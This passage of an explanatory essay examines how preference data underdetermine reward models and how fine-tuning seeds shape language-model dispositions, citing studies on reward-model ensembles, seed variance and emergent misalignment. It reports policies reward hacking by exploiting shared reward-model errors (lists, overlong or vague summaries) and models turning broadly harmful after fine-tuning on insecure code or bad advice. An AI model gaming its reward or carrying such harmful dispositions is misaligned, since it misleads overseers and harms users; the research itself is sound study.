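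The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of the predictions. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt because people compare only responses to the same prompt. These constants don't change how the reward model ranks responses to a prompt or which policy earns the most reward, since every response to that prompt gains the same amount.

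The constants do matter when comparing raw scores from two runs. One model may score a pair of responses 2 and 1, and another 102 and 101, although they make the same prediction. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) removed most of this freedom to shift the scores by adding a small penalty on $(r(a)+r(b))^2$ during training, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero.

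### What no number of comparisons can settle

Even if people compared every possible pair of responses a million times, their choices would not determine the constant for each prompt. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analysed how much of this ambiguity remains for several types of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They call a reward partially identifiable when unlimited data of a given type would still fit more than one reward function.

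They also give a condition for when the ambiguity is harmless. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and let $g(R)$ be whatever the developer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions. In other words, the data need not identify the reward as long as all the rewards that fit lead to the same result.

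Their setting is an agent that moves from state to state and earns a reward at each step, with later rewards multiplied by a power of a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Suppose people compare whole episodes. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode that starts in state $s_0$, the additions nearly all cancel:

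$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Ignoring the discount, this is like giving the agent 5 points for entering a room and taking away 5 when it leaves. If $\Phi$ is the same for all starting states, every episode's total shifts by the same amount, so comparing episodes can't reveal the change. If people compare only episodes with the same start, $\Phi$ can also differ between starts without the change showing. When the starting states are prompts, this gives the free constant for each prompt.

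Comparisons made in one environment also do not determine the reward for steps that cannot happen there. Skalse and colleagues point out that if a developer uses the learned reward in an environment with very different reachable states, the result will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

People who make mistakes can reveal more about their preferences than people who never do. If everyone always prefers A to B and B to C, their choices show the order of the three but not the distances between their rewards, so B could be nearly as good as A or barely better than C. An agent choosing between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C needs to know which. If people instead err as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the frequency of their errors gives the distances. For example, if people choose A over B 73% of the time, the gap in reward is 1. This works only if their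 errors follow the formula, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely to hold perfectly for real people.

### What a finite set leaves open

These results assume unlimited data. Real preference data also leave open questions that people could easily have answered but that nobody asked.

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and people have said that A is better than B and that C is better than D. There are 24 ways to rank four responses, and six of them fit both answers:

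| Ranking, best first | Best response | Fits the further answer "A over C" | Best of B, C and D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A B C D | A | yes | B |
| A C B D | A | yes | C |
| A C D B | A | yes | C |
| C A B D | C | no | C |
| C A D B | C | no | C |
| C D A B | C | no | C |

Two reward models could fit the data perfectly and still disagree about the best response, because A comes first in three of the rankings and C in the other three. One more comparison, showing that A is better than C, leaves three rankings, all with A first. If the developer only needs the best response, the feedback is now enough, even though B could still be second, third or last.

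However, the feedback settles only that choice. If the policy never produces A, the reward model has to pick the best of B, C and D, and the remaining rankings differ on whether that is B or C.

Asking about B and D instead of A and C would also have eliminated half of the rankings, leaving three. But only the question about A and C was certain to settle which response is best. If people had preferred B to D, A would have come first in two of the remaining rankings and C in the third.

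Ranking all the responses takes more comparisons than finding the best one, and the difference grows with the number of responses. Finding the best of 16 takes at least 15 comparisons, because each of the others has to lose at least once. Ranking all 16 takes at least 45 in the worst case, because 44 yes/no answers can't distinguish all 20.9 trillion possible orders. More comparisons are needed when answers are unreliable, and under the Bradley–Terry formula a person picks the worse of two responses 27% of the time when their rewards differ by 1.

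Many preference datasets contain only one comparison per prompt. A reward model must therefore score the responses to a prompt almost entirely by generalising from comparisons on other prompts. Separate training runs may or may not generalise in the same way.

### Twenty-five reward models trained on the same comparisons

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with T5, a family of Google language models that are small and old by current standards. They pretrained five copies at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. The pretraining seed set each copy's initial weights and the sample of web text it saw. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times on the same preference data, which produced 25 reward models per task and size. One task used comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and another used comparisons between replies from an assistant.

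The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest ones predicted people's choice between summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across the 25 runs. For the assistant's replies, the figures were 69.2% and 0.6 points.

The team then used the reward models for best-of-$n$ selection, in which a policy generates $n$ new responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same summary.

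| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

The models agreed far more often than chance would predict, so the comparisons and the models' shared biases had determined much of how they chose. But when choosing among 16 summaries, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time. As with the BERT models, runs that shared a pretraining seed were more alike.

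The other models' scores suggest that the chosen summaries were not quite equally good, so the different choices may matter. A random summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 scored 2.88 according to the reward model that picked it, 2.63 according to models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 according to models with a different one. About a quarter of the apparent improvement disappeared when a model with a different pretraining seed did the scoring. That share was almost the same with two summaries as with 64, although the gap in points more than tripled as the number of summaries rose. Larger reward models did not close the gap.

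Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself and can take it further from the original data. During training, the team regularly sampled five summaries per prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially between models with different pretraining seeds. The effect was strongest when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak. In an earlier workshop version, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues write that even best-of-$n$ promotes outputs on which reward models are more likely to disagree.

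A policy trained on one of these reward models therefore learns partly from chance features of that model's training run, and these may also affect the finished language model's dispositions. The measurements don't show which reward model was closest to human judgement, because no one asked people to compare the new summaries.

### Ten scores from one frozen model

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used a newer model and more varied data. They built ten reward models from Gemma-2B, a Google language model with two billion weights, using a mixture of public preference datasets. The ten were less separate than the paper suggests when it describes them as independently trained. The team trained one complete reward model, then froze its body, attached nine more heads and trained only the heads. Each head is a single layer that turns the same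 2,048 internal numbers into a score, so the ten models together have about 20,000 weights of their own and share the other two billion.

Even so, the ten heads' scores varied widely. For responses that people had preferred, the variance across heads averaged more than 4 in each of the four test categories, or a standard deviation of about 2. This variance could have come entirely from each head adding its own constant to the scores for a prompt, in which case the heads would have made identical predictions.

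Banerjee and colleagues therefore also calculated the difference between each head's scores for the preferred and rejected responses, which removes any constant added to both scores. These differences also varied substantially between heads, so the heads differed by more than constants.

This rules out constant offsets as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the heads ranked the responses differently. Suppose three heads give score differences of 2, 4 and 6. The variance is 4, yet all three score the same response higher, with predicted probabilities of 88%, 98% and 99.8%. A head that doubled another head's scores would also produce a large variance without changing any ranking. Counting how often the heads ranked the responses differently would have measured their disagreement directly.

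The spread may also overstate how much the data leave undetermined. The heads trained for about 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, so each weight would typically move by no more than about 0.02. Weights in a new layer of this width often start at about that size, so part of the spread could come from the random starting values. If so, more training on the same comparisons might have reduced it.

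### Why benchmark averages can still look stable

Benchmark averages vary much less. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing responses for annotation. After measuring how much chance in their pipeline affected the results, they decided to treat a difference as significant if it reached 0.02 on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, or 0.008 on the average of four tests for fine-tuned language models, with both scales running from 0 to 1. For comparison, the datasets they generated raised RewardBench 2 scores by 0.10 to 0.34.

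These averages can vary little even when the scores for individual responses vary a lot. A benchmark of this kind checks whether the reward model ranks the right response first, so heads that give score differences of 2, 4 and 6 all get the same mark. An average also hides which items each run gets right, as it did for the ImageNet networks. The T5 models had nearly equal accuracy on held-out comparisons, yet those with different pretraining seeds chose differently on 22% of pairs of new summaries.

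The responses in a benchmark are also fixed in advance, whereas optimising a policy selects for responses that its own reward model scores highly. A reward model that overrates one response in a thousand loses almost no accuracy on a benchmark. In best-of-64, such a response appears for about 6% of prompts and may be selected each time. Finally, all the models that Melikidze and colleagues evaluated began from the same language model, so their thresholds don't reflect variation between pretraining seeds.

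A stable average is enough to decide which dataset generally produces better reward models. To find out whether a second reward model would have led to the same policy, a developer needs to compare the two reward models on that policy's outputs.

### Combining several reward models

Training a policy on an ensemble of reward models should help if their errors differ, because when one model gives a bad response a high score, the others can pull the combined score down. Eisenstein and colleagues tried ensembles of five models and combined their scores using the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The choice of method made little difference, but how the models were pretrained mattered.

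The summary that one of the largest reward models scored highest out of 64 beat a summary from the unimproved policy 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 90.0% for one that varied the pretraining seed. The judge was a still larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model that had not seen the comparisons also favoured the ensembles' choices over those of single reward models.

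Reinforcement learning revealed a bigger difference. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, so a lower $\lambda$ means optimising the reward more aggressively. The table shows how the large judge scored the assistant's replies after training with the smallest reward models. The ensembles used the mean score.

| Source of the reward | $\lambda = 0.05$ | $\lambda = 0.025$ |
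| --- | --- | --- |
| One reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five with the same pretraining seed | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 1.75 | 1.22 |

In all three cases, halving the penalty $\lambda$ made the policy's replies worse, according to the judge. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward model. Varying the pretraining seed prevented most of the damage. With the largest reward models, halving $\lambda$ improved the replies in every case.

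Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) briefly describes ensembles whose members share one body and differ only in their heads, and others whose members each have a small set of extra trainable weights throughout the network. Earlier work found that the second kind protects better against reward hacking. This fits the T5 results, since members that share less can make more varied errors.

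Banerjee and colleagues used disagreement to make the policy more cautious. They multiplied the penalty for moving away from the starting policy by the variance of the ten heads' scores, so the policy could change freely only where the heads agreed. They trained 80 small language models this way and 80 with an ordinary penalty, again using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. With the ordinary penalty, 29% of the models ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 5% under the new method. The average score did not change significantly. Their mathematical argument for the method assumes that each score equals the true reward plus independent random error, so the errors tend to cancel out in the average and the heads can't all be wrong in the same way.

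### Errors that every reward model shares

The reward models were often all wrong in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies trained on single reward models developed several habits that ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds did not prevent.

The assistant, for example, began to answer in lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data used lists. After reinforcement learning, the share in the assistant's replies was roughly 50% for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, but the ones they preferred were still much shorter than the policy's. In a third task, the reward came from models trained without comparisons to judge whether a summary was consistent with its source.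 There the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

The bias towards long summaries shows how a finite set of comparisons can mislead every run. The rules "prefer the longer summary" and "prefer the longer summary up to a point" give similar answers for summaries of ordinary length. They differ only for much longer ones, which were rare in the comparisons. The reward models apparently all learned something close to the simpler rule, and the policy exploited it. The bias towards lists is harder to explain, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. Perhaps lists resemble something else that people liked, or perhaps the bias came from the web text and architecture that all the T5 models shared.

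Low variance within an ensemble is therefore evidence that its members agree, not that they are accurate. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, earlier work found that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the boundary between two answers but are overconfident far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move a policy that far from the data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

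### Asking people where the reward models disagree

Developers can also use disagreement between reward models to decide what feedback to collect next. In an approach called active learning, they ask people about the pairs on which the models' predictions are least certain, rather than about random pairs.

Melikidze and colleagues tested several rules for selecting pairs of responses to compare. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses. Small networks on top of one frozen language model then scored each response, and the team used the spread of those scores to measure uncertainty. A selection rule picked two responses, and a judge chose between them. The judge was also a large language model, which made it possible to compare many rules, but the results are therefore not about human feedback. Finally, the team trained new models on each resulting dataset.

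| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Average gain of the fine-tuned language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 0.339 | 0.120 |

Asking for preferences on the pairs with the highest uncertainty barely helped the reward models. The gain over random pairs was 0.019, just under the team's threshold for significance, and the fine-tuned language models did worse than with random pairs. Choosing pairs in which one response might be much better than the other worked well for both the reward models and the language models. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that such pairs give a clearer training signal than pairs of similarly good responses.

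The four-response example suggests another reason. After "A over B" and "C over D", three of the six remaining rankings put A above C, and three put B above D. A rule based only on maximum uncertainty would therefore rate the two questions equally, but only the question about A and C is sure to identify the best response. A developer who cares about the top of the ranking should choose questions that help identify the best response.

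Active learning also can't find the errors that all the reward models share. If every member of the ensemble gives lists high scores, the estimated uncertainty about lists is low, so the selection rule does not prioritise comparisons involving them. The networks in this experiment shared a frozen body, so the uncertainty estimate left out disagreement due to pretraining. The tests measured average quality, but not whether reward models trained separately on the new comparisons would agree more often.

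### Collecting comparisons on the policy's own outputs

Developers can respond more directly to the change in the policy's outputs by showing those outputs to people. They train the policy for a while, collect people's comparisons of its new responses, add them to the data, and retrain the reward model. This can correct shared errors because people judge the responses whether or not the reward models agree about them. For example, someone who sees a summary twice as long as it should be can prefer a shorter one.

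However, the paired responses have to differ in the feature being tested. Once a policy answers nearly every question with a list, most pairs of its responses will be two lists, and people's choices between them won't show whether they like lists. More pairs of this kind wouldn't help, just as more red squares and blue circles couldn't. Pairing the new policy's responses with an older policy's would avoid this problem.

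The improvement may also be temporary, since training a policy on the corrected reward model will shift its responses again, possibly towards ones the new comparisons don't cover. And if the people making the comparisons share the reward models' error, for example by being impressed by length, new data will reinforce it.

Eisenstein and colleagues kept their comparisons fixed, so their experiments don't show how much fresh ones would help. An experimenter could extend their design by retraining all 25 reward models after adding comparisons of the policy's outputs, and retraining another 25 after adding the same number of comparisons of ordinary responses. Both sets would then score the outputs of a new policy, and people would compare a sample of those outputs. The scores would show whether fresh comparisons make the reward models agree more, and the human judgements would test whether they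 agree on the right answer.

### Can finite samples ever be enough?

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, AAAI 2026) concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" when the number of possible situations is large and samples are finite, but the theorem behind this statement is narrower.

In Nayebi's model, people and AI systems with limited computing power exchange messages until their expectations about one or more objectives are close enough. They can evaluate an objective in a given situation and sample from one another's prior beliefs, but they have no other description of either. The theorem covers a class of procedures that use these samples to estimate one another's expectations. For any procedure in this class, there is a case in which two participants' prior beliefs differ by at least $\nu$ and the procedure needs at least on the order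 of $1/\nu$ samples before the first message.

Two participants who differ only over a very rare situation are unlikely to discover the difference until they have drawn enough samples to encounter that situation. Nayebi then chooses prior beliefs for which $\nu$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the number of possible situations, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with $D$. With $D = 20$, $e^{D}$ is about 485 million.

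The exponential growth comes from making the needle that rare. If 20 situations were equally likely, each would turn up once in 20 samples on average. The result therefore describes only the worst case. It also includes no policy that optimises a reward and no reward model that generalises. Like the count of all rules that fit a set of labels, it describes what can go wrong when sampling is the only way to learn about unseen cases. A trained reward model may score an unfamiliar response correctly because the response resembles familiar ones, although the lists and overlong summaries show that it may not.

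Nayebi's practical advice doesn't depend on the worst case. He recommends concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety, for example by deliberately searching for failures, instead of covering everything evenly. This advice is also useful for reward models because training changes how rare a response is. Replies in list form made up 8% of the human comparisons and about half of the trained assistant's output, so a representative sample of the original responses contained too few lists to represent the final ones.

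## Testing whether fine-tuned language models acquire the same dispositions

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can score new responses differently, so the language models that learn from them may also behave differently. Developers want a model to be honest, fair and careful even on subjects its training did not cover. Such a stable tendency is called a disposition, and researchers measure it by collecting a model's answers to many prompts. To find out whether the training data determine a model's dispositions, researchers usually fine-tune one pretrained model several times, often with only three random seeds, and test the resulting models on topics outside the training data.

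### Cognitive biases over three seeds

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational judgement. Anchoring, for example, means letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 such biases in language models. Most of their tests use pairs of prompts that differ only in the element that should trigger the bias. To test anchoring, one prompt asks what share of some equipment to allocate to a project, and the other first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A positive score means the model shows the bias people typically show.

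The team fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two sets of instructions with example answers. The Tulu-2 set contains conversations with an assistant, and the Flan set covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each model on each set with three seeds, which gave 12 runs. To save compute, they used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

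The three OLMo runs on Tulu-2 scored 45%, 46% and 45% on MMLU exam questions, and the three T5 runs on Flan all scored 51%. Some of their biases were much less alike:

| Model and data | Bias | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | Framing (swayed by wording) | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | Status quo (prefers no change) | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| T5, Flan | Endowment (overvalues what one owns) | 0.34 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
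| T5, Flan | In-group (favours one's own group) | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 |

Itzhak and colleagues treat any score within 0.088 of zero as neutral. By that standard, at least four of the 32 biases were positive in one T5 run on Flan and negative in another. They describe the overall variation as moderate, and many biases stayed near zero in every run. But the third T5 run showed a strong in-group bias that the other two lacked.

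They then asked whether a model's biases depend more on its pretraining or on its fine-tuning data. They treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models built on the same pretrained model were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models built on different ones. Models fine-tuned on the same data were 1.24 apart on average, compared with 1.28 for models fine-tuned on different data. Bias patterns were therefore about 11% closer when models shared a pretrained model, but only about 4% closer when they shared fine-tuning data.

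Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. Their evidence supports a larger role for the pretrained model than for the fine-tuning data, but grouping the models by either one separates them poorly. On a standard measure of separation, where 1 is perfect, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. The two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, also differ in architecture and size, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the pretraining text.

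Six models that other developers had built on Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same order, with scores of 0.10 and 0.01. This is weak confirmation, because six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible result would have a one-in-ten chance of occurring by luck.

### What a shared starting model hides

When the OLMo runs agree on a bias, the cause may be their shared pretrained weights rather than the fine-tuning data, as with the BERT runs that all misread passives. Fine-tuning with more seeds can't distinguish between these two causes.

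Suppose the score of run $j$ from pretrained model $i$ is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the average that the fine-tuning data would produce across all possible pretraining runs, $a_i$ is the effect of this particular pretrained model, and $b_{ij}$ is the effect of the fine-tuning seed. Runs from one pretrained model differ only in $b_{ij}$. If an experimenter uses $m$ pretrained models and fine-tunes each $k$ times, the variance of the average score around $\mu$ is

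$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{mk},$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of the two effects. If both variances are 1, three runs from one pretrained model give 1.33, and a thousand runs from it still give 1.001. One run from each of three pretrained models gives 0.67. For learning what the feedback does in general, three separate starts are therefore worth more than a thousand runs from one start.

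Repeated pretraining runs exist mostly for small models, so researchers who study larger ones need other checks. They can fine-tune the same starting model on different data. If behaviour varies more between datasets than between random seeds, the data had an effect. They can also fine-tune different starting models on the same data. If the models become alike, the data have overridden the differences between them.

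### Political opinions along five training paths

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, made both changes. They used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. For each pair of groups, they built 11 training sets, raising the share of the first group's answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

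The researchers combined three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to copy the given answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one, without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers from the model and reinforces those that receive more reward than the others. The five training paths were SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. The researchers applied each path to three pretrained models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, each with seven or eight billion weights.

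The researchers counted the answers that matched either group's majority answer and calculated the share that matched the first group's. On reworded versions of the training questions, every training path exaggerated the imbalance in the data. For example, Llama gave 72% Democratic answers after SFT on data that were 60% Democratic, and 26% after SFT on data that were 40% Democratic. On survey questions outside the training set, the models shifted in the same direction, but by less.

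For the party questions, the team repeated all five paths with two more seeds. The exaggeration appeared with every seed, and the typical standard deviation of the score was between 1.2 and 7.6 percentage points, depending on the model and path. These figures cover only reworded training questions, on which runs are more likely to agree than on questions with new content.

In all three models, SFT followed by DPO varied less between seeds than SFT alone. Another experiment suggests that this is because DPO tends to preserve a model's existing leaning, rather than because it makes the feedback more decisive. Liu and colleagues prepared 11 Llama models whose share of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 99%, then gave them all the same further training. A second round of SFT could bring every model to an even balance, using data in which each party supplied between 40% and 60% of the answers.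 DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started. It could move an extreme model back to the middle only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other party.

The same feedback can therefore remove differences between starting models or preserve them, depending on the training method. If a developer runs DPO three times from one model, the resulting models may agree closely because DPO preserved much of what they had in common at the start.

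Models with similar scores can also differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers. Liu and colleagues told Llama models to ignore earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Models that had favoured Democrats since the first training stage switched 14% of their Democratic answers, while those that were neutral after the first stage and favoured Democrats only after the second switched 39%.

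A further test casts doubt on whether the models had learned opinions. When the team reversed the order of the answer options but still numbered them from 1 upwards, the effect of the training data usually reversed. The models had apparently learned partly to prefer high or low option numbers. Survey options often run from strong agreement to strong disagreement, so "answer like a Democrat" and "pick a low number" can fit many of the same examples. Three seeds that all exaggerate the imbalance would look equally consistent whichever rule the models had learned.

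However, option numbers can't explain all of the results. The team had pairs of opinionated Llama models answer ordinary exercises, including free-form maths problems, and trained smaller models on those answers. The two sets of small models then leaned slightly towards their own teachers on the survey questions. The average gap between the two sets was 1.5 to 5.6 percentage points on the teachers' training topics, compared with 63 between the teachers. It was largest in a small OLMo model, so this transfer does not depend on the teacher and student sharing a pretrained model.

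### A side effect of shorter answers

In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), Hyojung Han of the company ThakiCloud studied behaviour that the training data did not address. Han fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 519 examples of short Korean answers with few lists. The share of responses containing bullet points fell from 97% to under 1%.

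Han then tested the model on KoBBQ, a set of questions about Korean social groups. In 8,139 of them, the description leaves out the information needed to answer, so the correct reply is "unknown". The starting model gave another answer to 18.6% of these questions. The table shows the percentage-point change in that rate after training on different versions of the answers.

| Training answers | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
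| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, in the new style | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 |
| Original long answers | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 |
| Original answers cut short | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 |
| Short, with expressions of doubt kept | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 |

As a side effect, stereotyped answers became more common with the new style in all three runs, by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. The largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest, and it was the only one clearly different from zero on its own.

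The second row makes the case much stronger. Both sets of runs used the same prompts, recipe and starting model, but the long answers moved all three runs in the opposite direction. The average gap between the two sets was 2.34 points, with an interval from 1.18 to 3.60. The shared starting model can't explain this gap. It may still explain why the runs react to short answers as they do, and a model from another pretraining run might react differently.

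The last row shows how misleading a single run can be. Han designed that version to test whether the loss of hedging caused the side effect, but one run suggested an increase in answers and the other two suggested a decrease.

To see what had changed, Han split the rate of stereotyped answers, $S$, into the rate of answering at all, $A$, and the share of answers that are stereotyped, $L$. Since $S = A \cdot L$, the change from the starting model (0) to the trained one (1) is exactly

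$$\Delta S = L_0\,\Delta A + A_1\,\Delta L.$$

When the starting model answered, it chose the stereotyped option about 86% of the time. At that rate, the 1.34-point increase in how often the model answered in the first run accounts for 1.15 points of the 1.24-point rise in stereotyped answers. The share of its answers that were stereotyped hardly changed. Han warns against concluding that the model's underlying preference stayed the same, since training also changed which questions it answered.

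### What three seeds cannot show

If a side effect were equally likely to go in either direction in each run, three runs would all agree one time in four. Comparing three runs with three controls helps only a little. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so even complete separation between the groups gives a two-sided $p$-value of 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs in each group, the lowest possible $p$-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

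Three runs also give a very poor estimate of the spread. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the observed value. If the scores are bimodal, all three runs may come from one group. As calculated earlier, a disposition that appears in none of three runs could still arise in as many as 63% of all runs.

A larger test doesn't solve this problem. Han's 8,139 questions measure each trained model quite precisely, but they say little about the next one.

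### Narrow data with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues took language models that had already had safety training and fine-tuned them on examples of insecure code. The models began giving harmful answers to unrelated prompts, including "I am bored", an effect known as emergent misalignment. Other researchers produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

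Fine-tuning data of this sort are underspecified. Suppose every training example contains reckless advice about money. At least three rules fit:

| Rule | Financial advice (training) | Medical advice (new) | Request for a poem (new) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Be harmful when giving advice | harmful | harmful | harmless |
| Be harmful about money | harmful | harmless | harmless |

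The models misbehaved outside finance, which was surprising because their training data didn't require it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports average harmlessness scores ranging from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question. The misbehaviour usually increased as a model fitted its training data more closely.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on chemistry answers that people had posted online. Training on the answers users rated lowest made the models broadly misaligned, and training on the highest-rated answers did too, but to a lesser degree. Part of the effect may therefore arise because fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain.

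### Looking for a narrower solution

If several rules fit the data, a different course of training might lead to a less harmful one. Zhang and colleagues tried to achieve this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, which set how large the changes to the weights are at each point in training. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, while others repeatedly raised it again, which might push a run out of one solution and into another.

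They looked for pairs of runs where one run fitted the training data better but also gave safer answers elsewhere. On the 24 questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, the largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100. Larger tests suggest this was mostly noise. On a set of questions about harm, the largest advantage in alignment score was 14.4 points with 24 questions, but only 1.5 points with 320.

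The runs may all have found the same solution, or different solutions that are equally harmful. The result covers one model and one dataset, and every run began from the same weights. The schedule changes how training proceeds from those weights, but some of the outcome may depend on the weights themselves. Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this when they used only the models' internal numbers from before the harmful fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variation between questions in how safe the later answers would be. The fine-tuning data also mattered, because different harmful datasets produced different patterns of answers.

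Soligo and colleagues' *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) offered a reason why runs keep reaching the general solution. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability. This makes sense if the narrow rule is the general one with an added condition. To give reckless advice only about money, a model has to tell financial questions from others, and training only on financial questions doesn't reward it for doing so.

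Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the models' internal representations of unrelated prompts in much the same directions as those of the training prompts. They suggest that models need sufficiently varied examples to learn where to stop generalising. If that is right, many runs would agree on the broad solution because they share a bias towards it, even though the narrow one fits the data just as well.

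### How the effect fades with distance

"Broad" may still overstate how far the misbehaviour spreads. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted which prompts would be affected before any harmful training. They ran each model on its future training prompts and averaged the resulting internal numbers to get a central point, $c$. For a test prompt with internal numbers $a$, they calculated the distance

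$$d = 1 - \cos(a, c),$$

which is zero when $a$ and $c$ point in the same direction. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were.

The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and dataset, with 822 test prompts from real conversations. In all 12, the models tended to give less harmful answers to prompts further from the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean harmfulness always falls as distance rises. Before the harmful training it was −0.07, so the distant prompts were not simply safer to begin with.

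Distance probably predicts the answer to a single prompt less well than −0.73 suggests. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the best network layer, although many other layers showed the same pattern. For three of the four datasets, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code models showed the effect even though nearby prompts were not more open-ended.

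The format of the examples mattered as well as their subject. The team rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format alone reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. This is hard to explain if the models learn a single rule such as "be harmful", because the rewritten examples are just as harmful.

Models that look equally misaligned may also differ internally. Li and colleagues compared the directions in which different kinds of harmful fine-tuning shift a model's internal numbers. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, although earlier research had suggested that the direction is always roughly the same. Removing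 the insecure-code direction from a medical-advice model made it more misaligned.

These results came from models of several families, so the fading of misbehaviour with distance doesn't depend on a single starting model. But each prediction used the internal representations of the same model that was then fine-tuned. Fine-tuning runs from that model would start with the same distances between prompts, which could make their misbehaviour spread in similar ways. Those distances might differ in a model from another pretraining run.

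### Trying to make good behaviour spread

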